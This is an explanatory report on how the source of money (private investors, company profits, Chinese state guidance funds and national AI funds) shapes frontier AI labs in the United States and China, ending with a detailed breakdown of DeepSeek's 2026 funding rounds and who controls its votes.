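# State-backed and market-funded AI development: how the source of money shapes AI labs in the United States and China

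## Who pays for AI labs, and how much

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best current level. Nearly all frontier labs are in the United States or China. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China has start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and large teams inside the internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Building a model costs far more at the outset than selling access to it brings in, so labs also need money from investors, banks, a parent company or a government. A lab is state-backed when it receives money, computing power, guaranteed purchases or legal privileges from a government or a state-owned body. It is market-funded when private investors and lenders who expect a return, together with paying customers, cover most of its costs. Many labs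 are both, and arguments about which country develops AI better, or more safely, often depend on how much of the labs' support comes from each source.

### What the money buys and how it arrives

A lab's largest expense is compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) it needs to train its models and run them for users. Labs also pay for salaries and data. Independent labs mostly rent their chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, OpenAI and Anthropic's compute spending goes largely to cloud capacity, and OpenAI's compute spending came to $16.3 billion in 2025. Costs rise as more people use a model, because every answer it produces uses chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Alibaba's AI lab and its Qwen apps took in 4.4 billion yuan (about $660 million) and made an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan. Alibaba attributed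 the loss partly to the cost of running the Qwen app, 饶 (2026) reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

AI labs get money in several ways. An investor who buys shares owns part of the company and gains only if its value rises. OpenAI raised $40 billion this way in March 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion. A lender expects interest and repayment whether or not the models succeed. A grant is public money, usually for research, that the lab doesn't repay or exchange for shares. Governments can also subsidise compute by covering part of a lab's bill for rented chips or by giving it time in a public data centre. Under a public contract, the government is a customer. Other revenue comes from subscribers and from companies that pay to build on the models. The latest estimates that Stanford HAI collected, which it calls directional, put annualised revenue at $25 billion for OpenAI, $19 billion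 for Anthropic and $53 million for Z.ai.

A lab inside a larger company can also draw on its parent's profits from advertising, shopping or games, and outsiders see little of this funding. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, slightly less than a year earlier because of its AI spending, according to The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. ByteDance did not need investors to approve a funding round before spending that money on its models.

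### Why "private America, state-run China" is wrong

The security-intelligence company Recorded Future found in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) that most of the companies behind China's leading models were in the private sector. The popular shorthand that American labs are private and Chinese labs state-run is therefore wrong about who owns the Chinese labs. These companies also raise money on international markets. In August 2026 Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares and earmarked all of it for AI. A month later ByteDance lined up a $29.6 billion bank loan, its largest offshore loan ever, having first sought $20 billion. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the loan, 丁 (2026) reported in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*.

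The Chinese government can influence how a company spends money that the state did not supply. Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance was giving a larger share of its budget to Chinese-made chips, partly to heed Beijing's call.

Governments also fund and influence AI development in the United States. Federal agencies committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The founding investors in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced at the White House in January 2025, include MGX, an investment company that the government of Abu Dhabi set up. By August 2026, the Congressional Research Service had briefed members of Congress on whether the federal government should own part of the labs, in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

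### Four ways a funder shapes a lab

Neither country's AI labs rely purely on state or market funding, so it helps to look at four aspects of how a particular funder affects a particular lab.

Funders shape AI development partly by choosing which labs get to grow. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, or 67% of the world's AI venture funding, according to PitchBook data cited in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026). A local government with an industrial plan may instead spread its money over hundreds of firms, most of which will never train a large model.

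Funders also attach conditions, which may include a board seat, a factory in a particular city, a preference for domestic chips or a promise about who can use the product.

Funders also differ in how long they will wait for a return. ByteDance has to repay its lenders in three years, or five if it extends the loan. Shareholders can wait longer, but they ask for dates. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told them in November 2026 to expect positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. A ministry working towards a national goal for 2030 does not have to defend quarterly results.

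Finally, if a lab fails, its shareholders may lose everything, or the loss may pass to banks, taxpayers or the founder personally, depending on the contracts and on whether a government steps in. A funder that expects someone else to pay for failure has less reason to choose labs carefully.

### The headline comparison

The most commonly cited measure of the gap between the two countries comes from Stanford HAI's AI Index. In 2025, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States and $12.4 billion into those in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1. Some reports transpose two digits and give the American figure as $258.9 billion. The chart in the Index shows $285.88 billion, and only that figure produces the 23 to 1 ratio.

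The count is based on the analytics company Quid's database of private financing deals, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The ratio changes considerably under other definitions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counted only venture capital for the same year and found $194 billion for American AI firms and $13.9 billion for Chinese ones, or 14 to 1. In Quid's figures for generative AI alone, the category closest to what frontier labs do, the ratio rises to about 110 to 1.

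The American lead was unusually large in 2025, when American private investment grew by 160% and Chinese investment by 32%. Since 2013, total American investment has been less than six times the Chinese total. Chinese fundraising then rose sharply in early 2026. Lee reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter alone, which is more than Quid found for all of 2025, though the two counts use different methods.

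### Spending from company profits

The larger problem with the headline figure is that it was not designed to include what companies spend from their own earnings. When Google or Tencent pays for a data centre this way, no investor buys a stake, so Quid has no deal to record. Companies report this spending in their accounts as capital expenditure, which is money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. In both countries, it is now much larger than private investment.

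Five American companies expected to spend a combined total of up to $828 billion in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion. The first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

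In China, Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and Alibaba spent 50.5 billion, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). Their combined spending was just under $20 billion. ByteDance doesn't publish comparable accounts, but it may be the biggest spender of the three. 丁 cites a Bloomberg report that it was discussing spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double its 2025 total. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs had forecast a little over $70 billion for all of China's leading internet companies combined. The ratio of American to Chinese spending by large technology companies is below 7 to 1, based on a more recent estimate from Capital Group, an American fund manager.

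| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $163.6bn | $1.5bn | 110 to 1 |
| Private investment in all AI, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 to 1 |
| Venture capital in AI firms, 2025 (OECD) | $194bn | $13.9bn | 14 to 1 |
| Capital expenditure of large technology companies, 2025 (Capital Group, in Lee) | $425bn | $57bn | 7.5 to 1 |
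| The same, forecast for 2026 | $791bn | $118bn | 6.7 to 1 |
| Private investment in all AI, 2013–2025 (Stanford HAI) | $757.3bn | $131.8bn | 5.7 to 1 |

Much of the remaining gap reflects the size of the companies. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, the Chinese cloud companies spent 111% of their cloud revenue on capital expenditure and the American ones spent 119%, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). Chinese firms are therefore about as willing to invest, but their businesses are smaller. Lee adds that those businesses stay small partly because China's big cloud companies earn 90 to 95% of their revenue at home, where a price war over AI models has limited what they can charge.

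Profits no longer cover the spending in either country. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Tencent and Alibaba had a combined outflow of 103.6 billion yuan, although Tencent's share came largely from advance payments for computing power. These shortfalls led to Alibaba's share sale and ByteDance's loan. Companies that used to set their AI budgets without answering to anyone else are taking on outside funders, who react quickly. On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of AI spending.

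So far the managers have mostly kept spending. Tencent expects its payments to stay near their peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026), and the American companies have told investors to expect further increases. But Wu said in November that Alibaba might lower its long-term target for computing capacity because governments were changing their rules on compute.

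Capital expenditure is a poor measure of what labs receive. It includes spending that has little to do with AI. Tencent's figure covers land-use rights, office parks and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026), and only about two-thirds of Amazon's in the third quarter belonged to its cloud division. Much of the computing power also goes to outside customers who don't train frontier models. Other customers are labs, so adding capital expenditure to private investment can count the same money twice. When investors fund Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, the same dollars can appear first as a funding round and again as chips in Amazon's accounts. A dollar also buys different amounts of compute in the two countries. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese buyers, and Alibaba attributed part of the increase in its capital expenditure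 to higher component prices.

### The state's share

Quid's figures for private deals and the totals for internet companies both exclude spending by China's state-owned telecoms companies. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom build data centres, rent out computing power and develop their own models. Their spending could grow. In 2026, Lee notes, Chinese authorities were reportedly considering a national network of AI data centres costing around 2 trillion yuan over five years, though the details were still open. That would be about $60 billion a year, half of what Capital Group expects China's large technology companies to spend in 2026.

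The other large omission is the government guidance fund, a Chinese state investment fund that puts public money into priority industries to attract other investors. Stanford HAI warns that its private totals probably understate Chinese investment because they leave out these funds. It estimates that guidance funds deployed $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The $912 billion figure comes from the main academic dataset on these funds, which Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) used in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of that paper by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy, puts the AI share at 23%, or about $210 billion.

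So two publications that draw on the same research differ by about $26 billion, most likely because they cover slightly different years (SCCEI describes the $912 billion as a decade's investment) or use slightly different definitions of an AI firm. The difference hardly matters for the funding of frontier labs, because both sums cover a very broad class of companies whose business involves AI in some way, and organisations that train general-purpose models are a tiny part of it. The period covered also ends in 2023, the year DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were founded, so most of the money had gone elsewhere before China's current labs could seek any.

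American investment far exceeds China's even with a generous allowance for state funds. Recorded Future estimated in 2025 that China's guidance funds were investing about $16 billion a year in companies with a likely connection to AI, "broadly defined". Adding all of that to China's $12.4 billion of private investment would cut the American lead from 23 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, since guidance funds mix public with private capital and Quid may already count some of their deals.

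Recorded Future judged that the US federal government probably spent more on civilian AI than China's central government, by up to several billion dollars a year, and that China spent more only when provinces and cities were counted. It had low confidence in its estimate for China's central government, whose budgets are opaque.

In 2025, Beijing launched a national fund just for AI with 60 billion yuan, about $9 billion. Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone was a third larger than that.

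## How Chinese state money reaches AI companies

Tencent and ByteDance can pay for much of their AI work out of profits. A start-up usually has to sell shares, often to a venture capital fund, which pools money from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies and hopes to sell them later for more. In China, most of that money now comes from the state. State-affiliated investors provided more than 90% of the committed capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

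Most such investors are limited partners, who supply a fund's money but leave the choice of investments to its manager. The 90% figure therefore describes who supplies the funds' money, not the state's share of Chinese start-ups. Start-ups also raise money outside these funds, as when Alibaba or Tencent buys shares in an AI lab with its own cash.

### Why foreign and private investors pulled back

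Foreign firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs financed much of China's first generation of internet companies. In 2018, deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture deals. By 2023 their share had fallen to roughly 20%, according to Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Foreign investors' own money was probably a smaller share in both years, because the measure appears to count the full value of any deal they joined.

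Wang attributes the fall to rising tension between the United States and China. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies, banning some deals and requiring investors to notify the government of others. Many international firms had split off their Chinese businesses, shrunk them or left by the time the order took effect in January 2025. Funds that raise dollars accounted for nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025.

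Chinese private investors couldn't fill the gap because their own funding was shrinking. Banks and other firms had sold wealth-management products to savers and put part of the proceeds into investment funds. In 2018 regulators restricted this practice, which had been the largest source of private domestic money for venture capital.

Venture funds then found it harder to sell their shares in Chinese start-ups, which is how they make their profit. They typically sell after a company lists on a stock exchange. In 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for anticompetitive behaviour and went on to discipline other internet companies. They opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi around the time of its New York listing, removed its apps from app stores and forced it to delist. The United States was meanwhile threatening to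 expel Chinese companies from its exchanges in a dispute over auditing. A New York listing, once the goal of most Chinese start-ups, was no longer realistic.

State-affiliated investors were already supplying almost four-fifths of committed capital in 2021, before the crackdown had its full effect and two years before Biden's order. Those events removed much of the remaining private money, but they can't account for most of the state's share. State-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions from limited partners in 2024, Wang reports, but venture fundraising that year sank to its lowest level in almost a decade, so the state's rising share doesn't mean it was spending freely.

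### From the finance ministry to a start-up

Chinese state money reaches AI companies mainly through the government guidance funds described earlier. Central and local governments began setting up these funds in the early 2000s. Beraja and colleagues found that local governments created an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018. The central government favoured the funds, spending through them was less restricted than other public spending, and local officials competed to have one. Since 2019 the average has fallen to 115 a year, as the economy has slowed and regulators have tightened the rules.

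Shenyang, an industrial city in the north-east, launched a fairly ordinary 1 billion yuan AI fund in 2026. According to *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金* (姚, 2026), the fund is managed by a city investment company and CITIC Goldstone, which set it up with the brokerage Zheshang Securities and other state-owned enterprises. The managers will look for robotics and manufacturing uses of AI in the city's established industries, including machinery, medicine and cars.

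Chinese officials call outside contributions to a fund like this "social capital". The term covers all money from outside the government budget, including money from state-owned companies and state banks as well as private investors, according to the translator of a policy document by the General Office of the State Council (2025). A city can therefore attract social capital by persuading one state body to invest alongside another. *Financing Technological Innovation in China* (Li and Ban, 2025) treats this joint ownership by many state bodies as a feature that distinguishes Chinese guidance funds from government venture funds in Europe and South Korea.

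Wang reports that the funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in committed capital by the end of 2024. This total counts money that was promised and includes infrastructure partnerships. Without those partnerships, it falls to 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion.

The largest recent addition is the national venture capital guidance fund, which the Ministry of Finance and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, launched in December 2025. The fund's money reaches companies in stages.

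The central government put 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) into a national fund company, which invests in three regional funds covering the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. State-owned investment firms manage the regional funds, and local governments, state-owned companies, banks and insurers add their own money to them. Each regional fund is worth more than 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). Wang puts their registered capital at roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each, which suggests that some of the planned money had not yet been formally promised.

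The regional funds then invest in smaller sub-funds and directly in some companies. The NDRC wants more than 600 sub-funds. At the launch, the regional funds signed letters of intent with 49 sub-funds and 27 individual projects. 姚 reported that the Beijing regional fund reached similar agreements with nine more fund managers at an event in Tianjin in mid-2026.

Private venture firms typically run the sub-funds and choose the companies, within limits described in *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025). A regional fund can't be the largest investor in a sub-fund. At least 70% of a sub-fund's money must go to seed or early-stage companies, and the average size of the sub-funds can't exceed 1 billion yuan.

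Suppose a sub-fund buys 20 million yuan of shares in a start-up. If a regional fund supplied a quarter of the sub-fund's money, 5 million of that came from the regional fund. If two-thirds of the regional fund's money came from the national company, about 3.3 million yuan came originally from the finance ministry. Other investors in the regional fund and the sub-fund supplied the remaining 16.7 million. When the sub-fund sells its shares, the proceeds pass back up the same chain, and each investor takes its portion.

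The government hopes to turn its 100 billion yuan into a trillion this way. Under the published limits, 600 sub-funds of 1 billion yuan each would hold 600 billion. The other 400 billion would have to come from additional sub-funds, the regional funds' direct investments or investors who buy shares alongside those funds.

Little of this money is likely to reach a frontier lab. In 2026 investors valued DeepSeek at 350 billion yuan (about $52 billion), so a sub-fund of the maximum average size would own less than 0.3% of the company even if it invested all its money there. Officials at the launch highlighted chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces and aerospace. Deals since then have included AI companies, but the fund's design favours small suppliers and firms that apply AI over those that train the largest models.

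### The National AI Industry Investment Fund

A different state fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, has bought shares in frontier labs. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the finance ministry created it in January 2025, days after the United States tightened its export controls on chips. It has 60.06 billion yuan and a 13-year life, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). Its only limited partner, the third phase of the state semiconductor fund known as the "Big Fund", put in 60 billion yuan, so the AI fund started with almost all its money and did not need to recruit private partners.

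The fund has never published a list of its investments. On 19 October 2026 an industry ministry official, Wei Wei, told reporters that it had backed a number of high-quality projects, without naming them. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) identified three direct investments from public disclosures, all in leading model companies:

- The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, which implies a stake of 0.28%.
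- It joined Moonshot AI's F round, which valued the company at $35 billion.
- It paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling AI, the video-model business of the short-video company Kuaishou.

战投观察 also searched company registers and found about 16 deals by the National AI Industry Fund. They include stakes of 8.95% in the security company Chaitin, 3.81% in the robot maker Deep Robotics and 0.8% in the long-established speech-technology company iFlytek. The fund also buys into much smaller businesses. In July 2026 it became a shareholder in a Beijing chip-design firm founded in 2023, whose registered capital rose from about 5.28 million to 5.41 million yuan, according to 每经网's *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (2026).

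In its first 21 months, the fund made visible investments of about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of its headline 60 billion yuan. It may have spent more, since a register can list a new shareholder without giving the price it paid. Even so, the headline figure is a poor measure of how much labs have received.

Wang describes the fund as aimed at early-stage ventures, but in these deals it bought small, expensive stakes in companies that had already succeeded. Although DeepSeek's round was its first, the company was worth 350 billion yuan, far more than an ordinary early-stage venture, and Moonshot had sold shares several times before. The fund's role can still vary considerably between rounds. 战投观察 reports that it led Moonshot's, which raised more than $3.5 billion, whereas Caixin mentions only that it took part.

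### How a 20-year horizon shrinks

Chinese officials present state funds as "patient capital" that can stay invested in technologies that take many years to pay off. The funds' official lifetimes are long but vary.

| Fund | Size | Official lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| National venture fund (Zhu) | 100bn yuan from the centre, 1tn yuan intended in all | 20 years: 10 to invest, 10 to sell |
| Dongguan AI fund (姚) | 500m yuan | 15 years: 7 to invest, 8 to sell |
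| National AI Industry Investment Fund (战投观察) | 60.06bn yuan | 13 years |
| Pingshan technology fund, Shenzhen (姚) | 2bn yuan intended | 10 years |

*China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025) gives the lifetime of the national venture fund, and 姚 gives that of the Dongguan fund. Companies can't expect a fund to wait for a return beyond its lifetime. A start-up that receives money in the Dongguan fund's seventh year has eight years before the fund must close. If the money first passes through a national fund and a regional one, each may take time to choose where to invest it before the company receives any.

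Wang argues that the real horizon is far shorter, often three to five years, because everyone who handles the money adds their own aims. Local officials change posts every three to five years, and their promotion depends on what they can show by then, so they have reason to prefer a project with measurable progress to research that might succeed under their successor.

Many local governments also require companies to put some of the money back into the local economy, a condition known as *fantou*. A model developer might meet it by opening an office in the city that invested. If three cities invest, it may need three offices, even if its engineers would work better together and it would rather spend the money on compute.

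The private fund managers lower down the chain are also under pressure to return money to their investors quickly. Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones, and fewer of their companies can now list on a stock exchange. Most managers protect themselves with redemption clauses, which let them demand their money back if a company misses a target.

Wang spent several weeks interviewing Chinese investors, start-up employees and former staff of state-owned companies. Her account explains well why people at each level would want quick results. It is harder to know how often they get their way, because her figure of three to five years isn't a statistical estimate of how long state funds keep their shares. Some have waited longer. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2017, led a funding round for the speech-technology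 company Unisound in July 2018 and stayed until it listed in Hong Kong seven years later, according to 战投观察. But the fund has good reason to publicise a success like Unisound, and such accounts are less likely to include companies that collapsed after impatient investors demanded results.

The central government seems to accept much of Wang's diagnosis. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council told local governments not to set up funds to attract investment, and encouraged them to reduce or abolish reinvestment requirements. It warned that too many layers of funds could defeat a policy's aims. It also told officials to stop judging a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year, a principle the finance ministry has since adopted for the national venture fund. Trial rules for government funds published in January 2026 repeated the warnings about copycat competition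 between funds and crowding out other investors.

Local practice has changed less than the rules. In September 2026 姚 described a new fund in Hunan province for weighing and measuring equipment. Its tasks include supporting an industrial park in the city of Hengyang and helping it recruit businesses, which is close to what the State Council had told governments to stop doing. The order only encouraged reinvestment, and a mayor who follows it still faces the same promotion timetable.

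### Which AI firms state funds choose

Haste and local obligations might lead officials to make bad investments. Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, whose data also produced the $912 billion estimate for guidance funds, examined what happened to the AI firms that received the money.

Government funds sent 73% of their money to other funds, many of which passed it on again, so the money was difficult to trace. Beraja and colleagues combined two commercial databases of venture deals with China's company-registration records. They then traced the shareholdings of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers, covering 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 firms. They linked more than 90% of the money to companies that produce goods or services.

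The study counted a company as an AI firm if its registered description included terms such as "machine learning", "robotics", "big data" or "automation". About 1.4 million firms met this test, and 9,623 of them had received money from government funds by 2023. The study measured each firm's performance by the number of software products it had registered.

Government funds chose weaker firms than private funds did. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had about three more products than comparable firms without venture funding, while state-backed firms had only about one more. The state-backed firms then grew faster in percentage terms. By the end of 2023, their growth exceeded that of unfunded firms by about 510 percentage points, compared with about 380 for privately backed firms, after adjustment for age and earlier output.

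Part of the state's advantage comes from measuring growth in percentages, which favors firms that start with fewer products. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while a firm that goes from four to fourteen grows by only 250% but adds twice as many products. The study's totals follow this pattern. With the same adjustments, state-backed firms ended up with about six more products than unfunded firms, and privately backed firms with about fourteen more.

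Government funds may back weaker firms for reasons other than poor judgement. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds are spread much more evenly, so they consider many firms that private investors never see. Stronger firms may also turn down state money.

Of the AI firms in the study, 4,115 received both state and private money, and about 71% of these received state money first. The order alone is weak evidence of influence, because funds that specialise in young companies tend to invest before those that prefer mature ones, whether the funds are state-owned or private.

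Beraja and colleagues have a better test. They took 6,679 AI firms that had received state money before any private money and compared the routes by which it had come. About half of these firms later attracted a private fund. The comparison group had received money indirectly, from another area's government through an intermediate fund. Relative to those firms:

- A direct investment by the firm's home government raised the chance of later private investment by 21 percentage points.
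- A direct investment by a government from elsewhere raised it by about 17 points.
- Indirect money from the home government raised it by 7 points.

Private investors thus seem to care more about whether a government picked a particular firm than about whether the firm has state money. Direct investment by the home government also had a larger effect for firms with few products (23 points) than for those with many (14 points), as one would expect if investors relied on the state's choice when they had little other information.

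### Good judgement or good connections

These results may mean that state funds are good at finding promising firms that other investors overlook, or that a state fund's backing itself brings contracts, permits and other favours. Such favours would help even a mediocre firm grow and would give private investors a reason to invest too.

The main argument that government funds chose firms well is that they had local knowledge. Firms backed by their home government had about as many products before the investment as firms backed by other governments, but had registered about two more by 2023. Local officials may have known something about these firms that was not in the records. Private funds had a similar and apparently larger advantage, of about five products, when they backed firms in their own area. Private funds have no public contracts to give out, so local knowledge can evidently produce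 this pattern without favours.

But a home government can be a firm's shareholder, customer and regulator, and its contracts can directly raise the firm's output. Three of the study's four authors found in earlier work that Chinese government purchases of facial-recognition software had stimulated innovation. They estimated government purchases of all kinds of AI at $5.6 billion a year. A private investor who expects government contracts to follow state investment could reasonably buy shares in a firm without thinking highly of its technology.

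Beraja and colleagues tested for local favouritism among firms with few products. Direct investment from distant governments brought in private money almost as often as investment from the home government did, so they concluded that local favouritism was unlikely to be the main cause. They did not rule out government connections more generally or more complex forms of corruption. Reinvestment requirements also weaken the test, because a distant city that makes a firm open a local office can also become its customer.

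The study compares funded firms with other firms, adjusting for age, location and earlier output, so it can't rule out that the funded firms were already about to grow for reasons only the investors could see. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing firms that narrowly won state money with firms that narrowly missed it, and recording the public contracts each group received afterwards.

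Counting registered products doesn't help settle the matter, because a minor application and a major language model each count as one. A firm that builds a slightly different system for every department in a city could register many products without any technical advance, and contracts from a friendly government would produce just that sort of growth. The paper also acknowledges that the deal databases tend to favour prominent, late-stage and successful investments.

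The firms that state funds backed clearly outperformed those without funding, which is evidence against the view that state funds mostly back hopeless or corrupt firms. The results don't show that officials are better investors than private funds. They also don't show that the returns justified the cost, and Beraja and colleagues call for more evidence on that question.

Government priorities can also redirect private money across a whole industry. The industry ministry published guidelines promoting humanoid robots in November 2023, and local governments followed with their own plans and funds. In the first nine months of 2025, start-ups building robots and similar machines raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 rounds, according to Wang. The robot maker Unitree, which had been fairly obscure, raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state and private investors after the guidelines were published.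 One of the state investors, the China Internet Investment Fund, had already bought shares in 2022, 战投观察 reports. Most of the private investment that followed could have been prompted by the company's promise, the policy or both.

In the study, private investors relied most on the state's choice when a firm had few results to show. By contrast, when the National AI Industry Investment Fund bought shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both companies had already released models that investors around the world knew.

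## What state shareholders own and control in Chinese labs

State investors own about 5% of DeepSeek, nearly all of it through a partnership managed by the founder's company. The size of an investment can be a poor guide to the investor's influence over a lab, which depends on its votes, its contract and how easily the lab could find money elsewhere. DeepSeek is a good case because it raised two very large funding rounds in 2026 and Chinese company records show who holds the shares.

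### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with mathematical models. According to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026), High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work until the lab took its first outside money in June 2026. DeepSeek had already become famous by then with no state shareholders.

DeepSeek's June round raised about 50 billion yuan. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Tencent invested about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The state contributed about 1 billion yuan through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, although many people had expected its semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, to lead the round.

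DeepSeek returned to investors within months. In its October round, it first sought 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). People familiar with the deal said DeepSeek had doubled its target because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and it worried about an AI bubble, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarised The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

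Tencent put in another 10 billion yuan, and CATL and its chairman together put in the same amount. The National AI Industry Investment Fund added 1 billion. Five other state-linked companies each put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan: China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment banks CITIC Securities and CICC, and the insurer China Life.

| | June round | October round | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about 50bn yuan | 105.5bn yuan | about 155.5bn yuan |
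| State share of the money | 2% | 27% | 19% |
| State money | about 1bn yuan | about 28.5bn yuan | about 29.5bn yuan |
| DeepSeek's value afterwards | 350–400bn yuan | about 615.5bn yuan | |

The 2% figure counts Liang's 20 billion yuan as part of the June round. Without it, the state's share was about 3%. Across both rounds, the state supplied 29.5 billion of the 155.5 billion yuan, or 19%. This differs from the simple average of the two rounds' percentages because the October round was twice as large.

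### From a share of the round to a share of the company

None of these percentages is the state's share of DeepSeek. In a funding round like these, a company sells new shares and the existing owners keep theirs. Investors who supply 27% of the money get 27% of the new shares.

Chinese companies record ownership as portions of their registered capital, a nominal sum much smaller than what investors pay. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan in November, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). The October investors therefore received 3.47 million yuan of the new total, or 17.4% of the company. If state investors paid the same price as everyone else, they got 27% of that stake, or 4.7% of DeepSeek.

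The National AI Industry Investment Fund also still had its shares from June, which made up 0.28% of DeepSeek when the company registered them in July, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The new shares diluted that stake to 0.23%, so the state's total is just under 5%. The fund's second billion bought only 0.16% of the company because DeepSeek's price had risen by more than half in a few months.

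Company records broadly support The Information's 27%. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists what each investor contributed to the partnership that holds the October shares. China Mobile and CITIC Securities each supplied 7.65%, a fund linked to China Life 4.78%, China Telecom 2.87% and two CICC-linked investors 1.91% between them. These add up to about 25% of the partnership.

Venture funds such as Monolith and IDG also invested, and some of their money may come from the state, since state-affiliated investors supply most of the money in Chinese private-equity funds. Monolith's 7.5 billion yuan came from a fund whose own investors include 13 listed companies, among them the drinks chain Mixue and the mining company Zijin. The state's interest is therefore probably higher than 5%, but a full count would require tracing every such fund to its original investors.

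The state investors also have different reasons for investing in DeepSeek. The National AI Industry Investment Fund exists to carry out national policy, while China Life has to earn a return for its policyholders. China Mobile and China Telecom have AI businesses of their own, so they could be DeepSeek's suppliers, partners or competitors. All of these investors ultimately answer to the government, but they are unlikely to want the same things from the lab.

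### Who controls the votes

DeepSeek had five registered shareholders after the October round:

- Ningbo Chengen, a partnership that predates the outside investors: 49.70%
- Liang Wenfeng in his own name: 25.60%
- Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership for the October investors: 17.27%
- Hangzhou Chengli, the partnership for the June investors: 7.04%
- the National AI Industry Investment Fund: 0.39%

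Liang owns about 67.42% of DeepSeek, directly and through partnerships, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). Under Chinese company law, the largest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles, need two-thirds of the votes. His holding would therefore be just enough to pass them even if all the other owners voted against him.

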